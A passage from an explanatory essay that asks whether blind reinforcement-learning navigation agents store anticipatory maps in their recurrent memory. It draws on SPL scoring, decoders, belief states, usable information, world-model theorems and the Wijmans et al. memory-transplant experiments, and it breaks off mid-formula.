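# Whether learned navigation agents build world models that go beyond a record of what they saw

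## What is a learned navigation agent, and what does it remember?

A learned navigation agent is a neural network trained to turn sensor readings into movements towards a goal, instead of following hand-written rules for finding a route. Traditional robot software builds a map from sensor data while tracking the robot's position on it, which is called SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping), and a planner then finds a route across the map. Learned agents can navigate without being given a map, a component for storing one, or a planner. The best agents built this way cross unfamiliar buildings almost as efficiently as if they had the floor plan.

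One possible explanation is that these agents build something like a map anyway, in the numbers the network carries from one step to the next. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on agents with almost no senses in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*. The paper won an outstanding paper award at ICLR 2023, a machine learning conference.

### Reaching a point in an unknown building

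Such agents are usually tested on PointGoal navigation. The agent starts at a random spot in an unfamiliar building and must reach a point specified by coordinates relative to the start, such as 5 m north and 2 m west. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) note in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* that the task is trivial in an empty space. It is hard in a building because walls and furniture often block the straight line to the goal. Anderson and colleagues also recommend that the agent end each attempt, or episode, with an explicit stop signal, so that it doesn't get credit for merely stumbling across the goal.

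Researchers score the task with two numbers. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent stops close enough to the goal. The other number, SPL (success weighted by path length), also takes account of how direct the route was. Each episode gets a score:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{L}{\max(P, L)} & \text{if the agent succeeded} \\ 0 & \text{if it failed} \end{cases}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the shortest walkable path from start to goal, and $P$ is the length of the path the agent took. SPL is the average of these scores over all episodes. Suppose the shortest path is 10 m and the agent walks 16 m before stopping at the goal. The episode scores 10/16, or 0.625. If the agent fails a second episode, that episode scores 0 however short its path was, and the SPL over the two is about 0.31. Many papers multiply SPL by 100.

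The appendix of the 2023 paper has "min" where the standard formula for SPL has "max". This must be a typo, because with "min" every successful episode would score at least 1 and SPL could never fall below the success rate. In the paper's results, SPL is far below the success rate.

*A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still defines SPL in the same way for agents that follow spoken or written directions. However, how close an agent must get to the goal varies a good deal. The threshold is typically 3 m in that field, but 0.36 m in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022) and 0.2 m for the blind agents of 2023. Scores from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

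### Training by reward

These agents need far more practice than a physical robot could get, so they train in simulation. *Habitat* (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) is a simulator that loads three-dimensional scans of real buildings and renders thousands of frames per second. *DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) used it to give agents 2.5 billion steps of experience in under three days, equivalent by the paper's estimate to 80 years of human experience. The best agents had a depth camera and an exact reading of their own position, but no map. They failed about one validation episode in a thousand and came within 3 to 5% of the shortest possible path.

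The only teaching signal is a number, the reward, that the simulator computes after each action. For the blind agents of 2023 it was

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 2.5 \cdot \text{Success} & \text{if the action is stop} \\ -\Delta d - 0.001 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\Delta d$ is the change in walkable distance to the goal. A step that brings the agent 0.2 m nearer earns 0.199, and a step that leads away from the goal costs about as much as it adds to the remaining distance. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights (its permanent parameters) so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Nobody shows the network a floor plan or grades it on drawing one.

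Training provides some information about layout, because the simulator measures distance around walls and the reward therefore depends on where the walls are. But the reward is not an input to the network, and there is no reward at test time, so the agent cannot learn the layout of a test building from it. Training can leave general knowledge of buildings in the weights, for instance that corridors tend to have two parallel walls. Wijmans and colleagues suspected in 2019 that their agents exploited such regularities.

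### A memory that starts empty

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. Anything the agent retains about one particular building has to go into its memory, a vector of numbers that a recurrent neural network passes from each step to the next. At step $t$ the network combines the new sensor readings $o_t$ with the old vector to produce a new one, and it chooses its action from the result. The blind agents use a common type of recurrent network called an LSTM (long short-term memory), whose memory has two parts, $h$ and $c$:

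$$(h_t, c_t) = \mathrm{LSTM}\big(o_t, (h_{t-1}, c_{t-1})\big)$$

An LSTM has learned gates that set how much old content to keep, how much new content to write and how much to pass on. The GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a similar design with fewer parameters. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) used a two-layer GRU in an agent that steered a robot to its goal in 92.5% of real-world episodes.

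The agent's memory is reset to zeros at the start of every episode. The final memory therefore depends on the readings from that episode and the weights that process them. The readings come only from places the agent has been, but the weights were learned from hundreds of other buildings and could in principle add information to the readings when storing them.

### The blind agent

Studying an agent that has to rely on its memory helps show what that memory contains. A sighted agent can look at a doorway and walk through it, so Wijmans and colleagues used an agent with no camera, microphone or touch sensor. At each step it receives the coordinates of the goal, its own position and heading relative to the start, its previous action, and a signal that it is close to the goal. The researchers added this signal because the agent otherwise did not learn to stop reliably. The position and heading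 readings are free of error, an advantage that no real robot has.

The agent's body is a cylinder 0.2 m wide and 1.5 m tall. It has four actions: move forward 0.25 m, turn left 10°, turn right 10°, and stop. The network is a three-layer LSTM with 512 units per layer. Each unit contributes one number to $h$ and one to $c$, which makes 3,072 numbers in all. The design doesn't arrange these numbers as a grid or tie any of them to a place. Training ran for about 2 billion steps in 483 scanned buildings.

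The test consisted of 1,008 episodes in 18 other buildings, with goals between 1.2 and 30 m away and no routes close to a straight line. The agent reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes, with an SPL of 62.9. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an average path efficiency of about 66% in successful episodes. A sighted agent with a depth camera, trained on a different and larger set of buildings, had nearly the same success rate (94.0%) but took much more direct routes, with an SPL of 83.0.

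Earlier blind agents had done far worse. One that Savva and colleagues trained for 75 million steps in 2019 succeeded in 35% of its test episodes in the same collection of buildings, though it was allowed only 500 actions per episode, compared with 2,000 for the later agent. In the *DD-PPO* experiments, a blind agent handled short trips, but its SPL fell to about 0.3 (30 on the scale used above) when the goal was 20 to 25 m away. Erik Wijmans, the lead author, said in Georgia Tech's *Like Humans and Animals, AI Agents Find Their Way Through Memory* (2023) that his first instinct on seeing the new results was that the team had made a mistake in the experimental design.

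Wijmans and colleagues put the sightless agent's score of 62.9 in context by comparing it with a "Bug" algorithm, a simple hand-written method inspired by insects. A Bug agent walks straight towards the goal. When it hits a wall, it follows the wall round to the other side and heads for the goal again. It cannot tell whether to follow the wall to the left or to the right, so the researchers gave it an oracle that always indicated the better direction. With this help, the Bug agent reached every goal, but its SPL was only 46. The learned agent took more efficient paths without an oracle, so it must be doing something better than plain wall-following. However, general habits suited to houses could explain part of the gain without any stored knowledge of the particular house.

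### How far back the memory reaches

Wijmans and colleagues next limited how much of the past the trained agent could use. At every step they reset its memory to zeros and rebuilt it from only the last $k$ readings. With $k = 1$, which amounts to no memory, success fell to nearly 0%. Performance improved as $k$ grew and levelled off only at about 1,000 steps, in which the agent covers 89 m on average.

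The researchers acknowledge that the procedure puts the network in a situation it never met in training, which probably partly explains the near-zero score. In tests by Savva and colleagues in the same collection of buildings, a hand-written rule that turned towards the goal and walked reached 12% of goals without any memory. To avoid this problem, Wijmans and colleagues also trained new agents with a fixed memory limit from the outset. These did better than the truncated agent at the same limit, but even with 256 steps, the most the researchers could train, they did worse than the agent with unlimited memory. The agents therefore seem to need a long memory, though the exact figure of 1,000 steps is uncertain.

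A long memory could still be simple. A list of the agent's last thousand positions, with collisions marked, would also be more useful if it were longer.

### Sensing walls without touch

The agent has no collision sensor. In Habitat, an agent that walks into an obstacle stops short or slides along it, so a command to move 0.25 m forward may produce a smaller or sideways movement. The agent can infer the collision by comparing its new position with the previous one, but this requires memory because the input at each step contains only the current position.

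To check whether the agent does this, the researchers used a decoder, a separate network that learns to read some property out of the memory while the agent stays frozen. Their decoder was a simple one that used a weighted sum of the memory's numbers to classify the last action as "collision" or "no collision". It was right 98% of the time in episodes it had not trained on. Random guessing would score 50%, and always giving the more common answer might score higher. When the researchers kept only the ten most informative of the 3,072 numbers, accuracy was still 96%. Those ten numbers fall into four clusters, one for collisions, one for forward steps without a collision and two for turns.

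Decoders of this kind have become a common tool for examining recurrent agents. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) applies linear decoders to the LSTM of a simulated drone that has to avoid other aircraft. They recover the drone's position and its distance from the nearest intruder, but they predict the drone's next action best. This is expected, because the network computes the action from the same vector that the decoders read. A high decoding score shows that information is present in the memory but doesn't show how it got there.

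The blind agent makes use of its collisions. It spends most of each episode close to a wall, as the blind agents of 2019 also tended to do, even though the reward favours short paths and following a wall is seldom the shortest route. Wijmans and colleagues offer two reasons. The agent can locate an obstacle only by bumping into it, and it never knows which building it is in. This is true even of the training buildings, because the coordinates start from a new origin and heading in each episode.

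They tested the second reason by training agents in a single building each, with one fixed coordinate system. In the three buildings they tried, these agents no longer followed walls and learned almost perfect shortest paths, with an average SPL of 99, but they failed completely when moved to a new building. Such an agent has the floor plan in its weights. The agent trained in 483 buildings has no floor plan of a new house in its weights, so any information it has about the layout must be in its memory.

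### A record, or a record with guesses

If the blind agent entered a room, bumped into the left-hand wall, and followed the walls along two sides to a door in the far corner, a literal record would contain its positions along those two sides and the points of contact. It would contain nothing about the middle of the room, where the agent never went. But the middle of a room is usually open floor, and the network had many chances to learn this in training. Its weights could therefore have added to memory, as the agent moved, a guess that the middle of this room was open too.

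An occupancy map, a top-down grid that marks each cell as blocked or free for the agent's body to move through, illustrates the difference. One could use a literal record to fill in a narrow strip of cells along the agent's path and a few blocked cells beside it. If the memory also held guesses, one could fill in cells in the middle of the room as well.

The agent's success rate, long memory and collision units would all be compatible with a good log of where it went and what it hit, so they don't show whether its memory holds anything more. Wijmans and colleagues nevertheless concluded that it does, including "anticipatory inferences about previously unexplored spaces being navigable". They based this on a second agent that started with the first one's final memory and took shortcuts across floor that the first had never crossed. They also trained a decoder to draw occupancy maps from the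 memory, including places that the agent had not visited. The question is whether the memory's 3,072 numbers already contained guesses about such places when the first agent stopped, or recorded only what happened on the way.

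## What would count as going beyond a record of what was seen?

Wijmans and colleagues credited the blind agent's memory with anticipatory inferences and also wrote that it is "not simply a 'literal' episodic summarization". The second claim is much easier to satisfy. A memory that leaves something out or changes the order is no longer a literal summary, but neither change adds a guess about unseen floor. Calling the memory a map doesn't show that it contains such guesses either. Wijmans and colleagues use "map" for any spatial representation that supports intelligent behaviour such as taking shortcuts, and a tidy record of visited floor could support some shortcuts. They distinguish this from the "cognitive map" that John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel described in 1978, which lets an animal reach a goal from any starting place without outside information about where it is. The blind agent reads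 its position at every step, so it has no chance to show this ability.

### Four kinds of memory

The agent that followed two walls of a room to a door in the far corner could have a full record in memory, with every reading and action in order, or a selective record, which keeps only part of this. Wijmans and colleagues found that their agents' memory preserves less about detours than about the rest of the path. If the agent in the room wandered into a dead end and back, a selective record might contain the route without the dead end. Someone who followed that route would reach the door faster than the agent did, without leaving the agent's path. A shorter second trip therefore does not prove that the agent was guessing.

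The same content could be arranged by place instead of by time, as a map. When the agent returns to a spot it passed 500 steps earlier, the map puts the two visits next to each other, so the end of one stretch of the path can be joined to the start of another. The agent may never have walked the resulting route in that order, but it has walked every part of it. Every other cell of the map stays unknown.

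Lastly, the map could include inferences about some of the unknown cells, such as those in the middle of the room. Only a memory extended in this way holds anticipatory content, meaning stored content about places or events the agent has not yet sensed.

In practice, the boundary between a plain map and an extended one is blurred. If two stretches of path run side by side 10 cm apart, treating the gap as free floor is technically an inference, but a minor one. Rounding the path to 25 cm grid cells could fill the same gap by accident. So it matters how far from the path the inferences extend, as well as whether there are any.

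### Beliefs about an unseen building

Probability theory provides a standard for how firm a guess should be. The usual framework is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step the world is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, the state changes, and the agent receives an observation $o$ that may reveal only part of the new state. Wijmans and colleagues describe navigation in an unknown house as a POMDP. The state consists of the layout of the house and the agent's position and heading. The blind agent observes its position and heading exactly but can't observe the layout at all.

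The belief state $b_t$ is the probability distribution over states given everything observed and done up to step $t$. It can be updated one step at a time:

$$b_t(s') = \frac{O(o_t \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o_t \mid s'') \sum_s T(s'' \mid s, a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s)}$$

Here $T$ is the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and $O$ is the probability of an observation in a given state. The sum in the numerator gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by $O$ gives more weight to states that fit the new observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

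The formula becomes simpler for the blind agent, because the house doesn't change during an episode. If $m$ is a candidate layout and $x_t$ is the agent's position and heading, then

$$b_t(m) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, m)\; b_{t-1}(m)$$

Each candidate layout gains or loses probability according to how well it would have predicted the agent's latest movement. Past movements are therefore useful even to an agent that always has its exact position. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that such movements help to identify an unknown environment even if the agent can observe its physical state. The starting belief $b_0$ reflects how common each layout is among buildings in general, which the agent can learn from experience of other buildings.

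A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. The agent has followed a wall for 5 m. Suppose that such a wall borders a corridor with probability 0.6 and a room with probability 0.4. Now consider a cell some way out from the wall that the agent hasn't visited. In a corridor, the opposite wall would usually be there, so the cell is blocked with probability 0.9. In a room, only furniture would block it, with probability 0.2. The overall probability that the cell is blocked is

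$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62$$

The agent then steps sideways, away from the wall, and doesn't bump into anything. Suppose this has a probability of 0.3 in a corridor and 0.9 in a room. Multiplying the old probabilities by these figures gives 0.18 for the corridor and 0.36 for the room, and dividing by their sum gives 1/3 and 2/3. If the sideways step has no bearing on the cell except through the question of corridor or room, the new probability that the cell is blocked is

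$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.9 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.2 \approx 0.43$$

The best guess for this cell has changed from blocked to free, although the agent still hasn't been there. In a literal record, the cell would be "unknown" both before and after the step.

Anticipatory content doesn't have to consist of probabilities, so a memory could hold guesses about unseen floor without being anything like a belief state. After the first 5 m, it could just store the conclusion "corridor". *Belief Memory* (2026) criticises existing memory systems for language-model agents for turning partial evidence into fixed conclusions in this way. If the corridor has probability 1, no later observation can lower it, and the cell still has a 0.9 probability of being blocked even after the sideways step.

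A network could not store the full belief state for a house, because even a grid of 10 by 10 cells has $2^{100}$ possible layouts, about $10^{30}$, and each would need its own probability. At best, the network's memory could hold a summary of the belief. We have some reason to expect such a summary, because the belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that an agent that has it needs nothing else from the past to act optimally.

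Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, looked for such summaries. They trained recurrent networks with reinforcement learning on small problems for which they could calculate or approximate the correct belief, and estimated how much information the networks' memories shared with it. During training, the shared information rose for parts of the state that mattered to the task and fell for parts that didn't. Agents whose memories shared more information with the belief also tended to earn more reward.

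This suggests that reward can make a memory's contents more like a belief. But the belief is calculated from the history, so no memory could share more information with it than a complete log of that history. A memory could therefore score highly on this measure without containing any inferences.

### Why the memory can't contain more information than the record

The claim about blind agents has the same problem. An agent's memory depends only on what happened in the episode and on weights learned in other houses, so it is unclear where additional information about the house could come from.

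Information theory has a precise answer, which is that there is none. Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, entropy, is written $H(Y)$, and the information that $X$ carries about $Y$ is the average reduction in uncertainty from knowing $X$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Let $R$ be the full record of the episode, $M$ the memory that the network calculates from it, and $Y$ the answer to the question of whether some unvisited cell is blocked. The data-processing inequality is a theorem according to which calculation can't add information, so

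$$I(M;Y) \le I(R;Y)$$

In the corridor example, the cell is blocked with probability 0.62 before the sideways step, an uncertainty of 0.96 bits. A bump would raise the probability to 0.84, and a clear step would lower it to 0.43. Averaged over these two outcomes, the remaining uncertainty is 0.83 bits, so the outcome of the step carries about 0.13 bits of information about the cell.

A literal record would contain "bump" or "no bump". An anticipatory memory might instead contain a forecast, such as 0.84 or 0.43. Anyone who knows the general statistics of buildings can convert one into the other, so both carry exactly 0.13 bits and Shannon's measure can't distinguish them.

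Researchers who study language models have run into the same problem. They often train a small network, called a probe, to read a property such as a word's part of speech from a model's internal numbers. If calculation can't add information, those numbers can't contain more about parts of speech than the original sentence. Some researchers concluded that probing is pointless, but *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) concludes that Shannon information is the wrong thing to measure. It points out that a code which gave every sentence its own arbitrary whole number would carry as much Shannon information as a good language model's internal numbers, but would be far less useful.

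For the blind agent, too, going "beyond the record" has to mean that the network has already applied regularities learned in training, such as that corridors usually have two walls, and has stored the result in an easily usable form. It can't mean that the network has more information about the house than the record contains.

### Information that a limited reader can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines "easy to use" mathematically. Its motivating example is an encrypted message. By Shannon's measure, the message carries as much information as the plain text, because a reader with unlimited computation could decrypt it. But a reader with realistic limits on computation gets almost nothing from it.

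Xu and colleagues therefore specify which prediction rules the reader is allowed to use. They call this set of rules $\mathcal{V}$. Each rule $f$ takes an input $x$ and assigns a probability $f[x](y)$ to each possible answer $y$. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any allowed rule can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

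The penalty is large when the rule gave a low probability to the true answer. The usable information is the improvement over the best allowed rule that receives no input, written $\varnothing$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, this is the same as Shannon's measure. If it contains only some, calculation can increase the usable information.

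Suppose, for example, that a record contains two turns the agent has made, stored as +1 for left and −1 for right. The direct route back to the start is open if both turns were in the same direction and blocked if they were in opposite directions, and all four combinations are equally common. The record then determines whether the route is open, so it carries 1 bit of Shannon information about this. But suppose a decoder can use only weighted sums of the stored numbers, like the one that detected collisions from the blind agent's memory. No weighted sum separates (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) from (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), so the decoder can do no better than answer "50%" every time, and the usable information is 0.

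Now suppose the network multiplies the two numbers during the episode and stores the product, which is +1 if the way is open and −1 if it is blocked. The same simple reader then gets the full 1 bit. This doesn't break the data-processing inequality, because the multiplication only makes existing information more usable and creates none. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about the features that a model extracts from a dataset. Conversely, according to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), a representation that encodes something in a highly nonlinear form may contain plenty of information about it but very little that is usable.

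The result depends on what reads the memory. A network with one extra layer could do the multiplication itself and get 1 bit from the raw turns. So anyone who claims that a memory contains a guess in usable form has to say who or what would use it.

One also has to say what the memory is being compared with. Hewitt and colleagues extended the definition to measure what a representation adds to some baseline $B$:

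$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(M \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, M)$$

In practice, researchers train one reader on the baseline $B$ alone and another on $B$ together with the representation $M$, then subtract the first score from the second. This is better than comparing a reader of $M$ alone with a reader of $B$, because $M$ might omit most of the path but contain a good guess about the middle of the room. The omissions could then hide the value of the guess. When both readers have $B$, $M$ is not penalized for what it omits.

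A map that shows the visited floor and the points of contact, with everything else unknown, is a fairer baseline $B$ than the raw list of readings. A weak reader might be unable to work out from the raw list even where the agent has been. A memory that only arranged the visited places on a map would then improve the reader's predictions for unvisited cells, since cells next to the path are often free. Anything the memory adds to the map baseline is more likely to be a real inference.

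This leads to a stricter definition. An agent's memory has anticipatory content about a place if the agent has not sensed that place and a reader of stated, limited power can predict what is there better with the memory than with a map of the visited ground alone. A general tendency to treat unknown floor as free doesn't count, because it would be the same in every house and the reader could learn it without the memory.

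### Where the guess could be made

The inference could still happen in three places. In the corridor example, the network might calculate during the episode that the cell is probably free and write this into its memory. This is the only one of the three cases in which the memory contains the guess.

Alternatively, the memory might record only a wall for 5 m and then a clear step sideways. When the agent later chooses a route, the weights that turn memory into action could supply a guess about the rest of the room, because they were trained on hundreds of buildings. The agent would then cut across the room just as if the guess had been in its memory. The same could happen with a second agent that starts with the first one's final memory, since it too has trained in many houses.

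The inference could also happen outside the agent, in the decoder that draws floor plans from its memory. The decoder is trained on many memories paired with true floor plans, so it can learn for itself that walls tend to come in pairs. It may then draw two walls when the memory contains only one. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They note that predicting unseen space also requires knowledge of how buildings are usually structured, and they call the agent's memory "necessary but not sufficient" for it. That leaves open whether this knowledge has shaped the memory or only the decoder. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern about decoders in general, that the model of the world might be in the agent, in the decoder, or in the two together.

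These possibilities are hard to separate because a recurrent network reads its old memory and writes a new one at every step, so a guess it makes while choosing an action may be in memory a moment later. The 2023 claim depends on what the memory contained when the first agent stopped. Good maps and shortcuts don't establish that without experimental controls that show where the inference was made.

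### Must a competent agent contain a world model?

Such experiments might be unnecessary if one could prove that every good navigator has a model of its surroundings. People have long disagreed about this. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to it directly. The "good regulator theorem" of 1970 says that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. This only appears to contradict Brooks because, as Richens and colleagues explain, the theorem's "model" can be a rule that prescribes the same action in every situation.

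Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result. A world model, in their sense, is an estimate of the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. They assume a finite environment in which the agent can see the full state, can get from any state to any other, and faces the same probabilities throughout. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable. One can then recover a world model from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

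$$\big|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1 - P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the true probability is 0.8 and the agent can handle goals of depth 101 while falling at most 20% short of the best achievable performance, the estimate is within about 0.06 of the truth. An agent that handles longer sequences must contain a more accurate model.

The proof works by giving the agent a series of dilemmas. Suppose a robot gets over a high doorstep in 80% of attempts, and a researcher wants to find out this figure from the robot's behaviour alone. The researcher sets the robot the goal of attempting the doorstep ten times and either succeeding at most $r$ times or succeeding more than $r$ times. The robot must commit to one option with its first action.

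If $r$ is 7, the better option is "more than 7", which has a probability of 68%. If $r$ is 8, "more than 8" has a probability of only 38%, so "at most 8" is better. A perfect agent therefore switches options when $r$ reaches 8, and 8 out of 10 is a good estimate of the true probability. More attempts give a finer estimate. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, so the error also depends on $\delta$.

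The method also worked when an agent broke the theorem's assumptions. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. However, an agent whose goals concern only the next state doesn't need a world model, and Richens and colleagues proved that no method can extract one from it.

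The theorem doesn't cover the blind agent. PointGoal agents accept only coordinates as goals, so nobody can pose these dilemmas to them. Richens and colleagues also state that their proof covers only environments the agent can observe fully, and the blind agent can't see the layout of the house.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this restriction and also allows agents to act partly at random. Random choice makes the model harder to extract. An agent that chooses between two options by tossing a coin always achieves at least half the best possible probability of success, without revealing which option is more likely to succeed. The extended theorem therefore requires $\delta$ to be below 1/2. For the doorstep, with $\delta = 0.2$ and goals of depth 201, its bound on the error is about 0.07, compared with 0.045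 for a deterministic agent under the original theorem. Cifuentes also shows that choices between just two sequences of sub-goals are enough to recover a model from a deterministic agent, so the agent doesn't have to be as general as the original theorem assumed.

The result for hidden states surprisingly holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. According to Cifuentes, this is because the goals have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually attempt the doorstep as often as required. Only the first decision, choosing the likelier option, takes any knowledge. The goals also refer to the true states of the world, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the true probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result may fail if speed matters, as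 it does for the blind agent, which loses a little reward with every step.

Both theorems also require that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is an obstacle to applying them to navigation in unknown houses. If the layout of the house is part of the hidden state, the agent cannot do this within an episode, because no action turns one house into another.

Even without this problem, we could learn little about memory from the theorems. The proof, as Cifuentes presents it, uses only the agent's first action for each goal. At that point a recurrent agent's memory contains almost nothing about the episode, so the recovered model must be in the weights. This matches the agents that Wijmans and colleagues trained in a single house, which had the floor plan in their weights. But the claim about the general blind agent concerns a house that is new to it. Richens and colleagues also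 caution that their theorem establishes only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, addresses memory more directly. An agent that has seen part of an episode has to bet on what would happen if it carried out some sequence of actions, such as whether it would hit something on the way to a particular cell. The bet can depend on the past only through the agent's memory. Nayebi proved that an agent can't do well on average if its memory is the same after two histories that call for opposite, confident bets.

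In the corridor example, the agent should bet on "blocked" after a bump (0.84) and on "free" after a clear step (0.57). If its memory is the same in both cases, it has to bet the same way and will be wrong too often in at least one of them. If the evaluation consists only of this bet and the two histories are equally common, Nayebi's theorem implies that such an agent's success rate falls short of the best possible rate by at least 12% on average. To avoid this shortfall, the agent's memory must differ between the two histories.

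But it doesn't have to contain the probabilities. Nayebi shows that simple bets of this kind reveal only which outcome is more likely, even if the agent bets perfectly. Recovering the probability requires offering the agent a choice between the bet and a lottery with known odds, and repeating this with different odds. The requirement also covers only distinctions that the tasks test, so an agent that never has to bet on the middle of a room can forget everything about that area.

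Nayebi calls the memory that such tasks require "belief-like", but the theorem requires only that the memory preserve certain differences between histories, and a full record preserves all of them. An agent with a perfect log of bumps and movements, and weights that can work out the odds when it has to act, would win as many bets as one that had stored the odds in advance. Competence alone therefore can't show whether the memory contained a guess about this particular house at the end of the episode.

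## Does a transplanted memory lead a second agent over ground the first never crossed?

An agent could navigate well with only a log of its trip, so Wijmans and colleagues needed an experiment to show what the blind agent's memory contained when it stopped. They took the idea from a study of chimpanzees that the psychologist Emil Menzel published in 1973. A person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. Once free to collect the food, the chimpanzee took shortcuts instead of retracing the person's steps, and reached the food faster.

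Like the chimpanzee experiment, the experiment with blind agents tests whether a memory of one trip allows a better second trip. But a chimpanzee carried in someone's arms can look around and may well have seen the open ground it later crossed, so its shortcuts don't require guessing about ground it hadn't sensed. The blind agent can't look around, so if its memory marks floor beside the path as free, it must have inferred this.

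### Moving the memory

The first agent walks from a starting point S to a target T in the usual way. The researchers then copy the 3,072 numbers in its memory into a second agent, which has to make the same trip again:

$$(h_0, c_0)^{\text{second}} = (h_{\text{end}}, c_{\text{end}})^{\text{first}}$$

In another version of the task, the second agent starts at T and has to find its way back to S.

Sending the first agent out again would not have worked as well, because it had always started with an empty memory in training and had no practice starting a trip with a full one. The second agent has the same design, sensors and reward as the first and trains in the same buildings, but it has its own weights and trains with memories that the first agent has produced. Nothing passes back from the second agent to the first. The first agent receives no reward for the second agent's success, so training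 does not encourage it to store anything for the second agent's benefit.

Both agents use the same coordinates, so a wall that the first agent hit 3 m north of S is also 3 m north of S for the second. On the repeated trip, the second agent starts at S but faces the way the first agent was facing when it stopped at T. On the return trip, it starts where the first agent stopped, with the same heading. The test buildings are new to both agents, so any information the second agent has about the building at the start, apart from its position and heading, must come from the transplanted memory.

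### How much the memory is worth

On the same trip, the second agent scored an SPL of 85.0, compared with 62.9 for the first. The best sighted agents that Wijmans and colleagues knew of scored 84, so they wrote that "the memories of a blind agent are as valuable as having vision". The comparison favors the blind agents, because a sighted agent scores 84 on its first visit to a building, whereas the second agent has the memory from the first agent's visit.

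The researchers also tested second agents that started with either an empty memory, with every number set to zero, or the memory of an untrained network with random weights. They moved the untrained network along the trained agent's path, so that it received the same readings, to check whether an LSTM that had never learned to navigate would still end up with a useful memory. The untrained network's memory was no more useful than an empty one, and the trained agent's memory beat both by 13 points of SPL and 4 percentage points of success.

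However, the untrained network's memory is not a substitute for a literal record, because an LSTM with random weights usually loses old content within a few dozen steps, and a single detour can last longer than that. The second agent that received this memory probably had little information about the early part of the trip. None of the second agents received an accurate log of where the first agent had been.

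The 13 points are a fairer estimate of the memory's value than the 22 points between 62.9 and 85.0. The first agent failed to reach T in 50 of 1,008 episodes. The researchers dropped these episodes from the second agent's test because there was no trip to repeat, but counted them as zeros in the first agent's score. Without them, the first agent would have scored about 66.

If the trained memory adds 13 points, the second agents with an empty memory must have scored about 72, which is 6 points more than the first agent on the same episodes, although it also started with an empty memory. Wijmans and colleagues don't explain the difference. Part of it could come from the starting direction. The second agent's compass shows which way the first agent was facing at T, and this may reveal the side from which the first agent approached. This clue is more obviously useful on the return trip, because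 going back the way the first agent came is often a good start.

Whatever the reason, all the second agents have these advantages, whichever memory they start with, so the 13-point gain comes from the memory alone. The effect is large, closing nearly half the gap between 72 and a perfect score of 100. An agent that always succeeds and is equally efficient on every trip would walk 11.8 m instead of 13.9 m to a goal 10 m away.

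The trained memory was about equally useful on the return trip, which Wijmans and colleagues take as a sign that it is map-like. The result is evidence against a memory that stores only a sequence of turns, since that would be awkward to reverse. But the memory could still be a list of positions, which works just as well backwards.

### Leaving out detours

The second agent could do better than the first by skipping parts of the old route, by crossing ground the first agent never crossed, or both. Only crossing new ground could be evidence that the transplanted memory has anticipatory content, because a record of the old route that omits dead ends would be enough to explain the gain from skipping.

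The first agent often took detours that the second could leave out. Wijmans and colleagues marked the detours by hand in 216 randomly chosen episodes, defining a detour as a stretch of path that roughly forms a loop. They found at least one in 62% of the episodes and an average of 0.95 per episode. The average detour took 101 steps and covered 8.23 m.

So detours added nearly 8 m to the average path. When the shortest path is 15 m, the first agent, at its average efficiency of about 66%, walks nearly 23 m, which is also about 8 m too far. This estimate is rough because it combines averages from different sets of episodes, but it suggests that detours could account for much of the first agent's inefficiency. An agent could easily gain 13 points just by skipping some of them.

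To measure what the second agent actually did, the researchers compared the two paths point by point. For a path $A$ and a path $B$, they calculated

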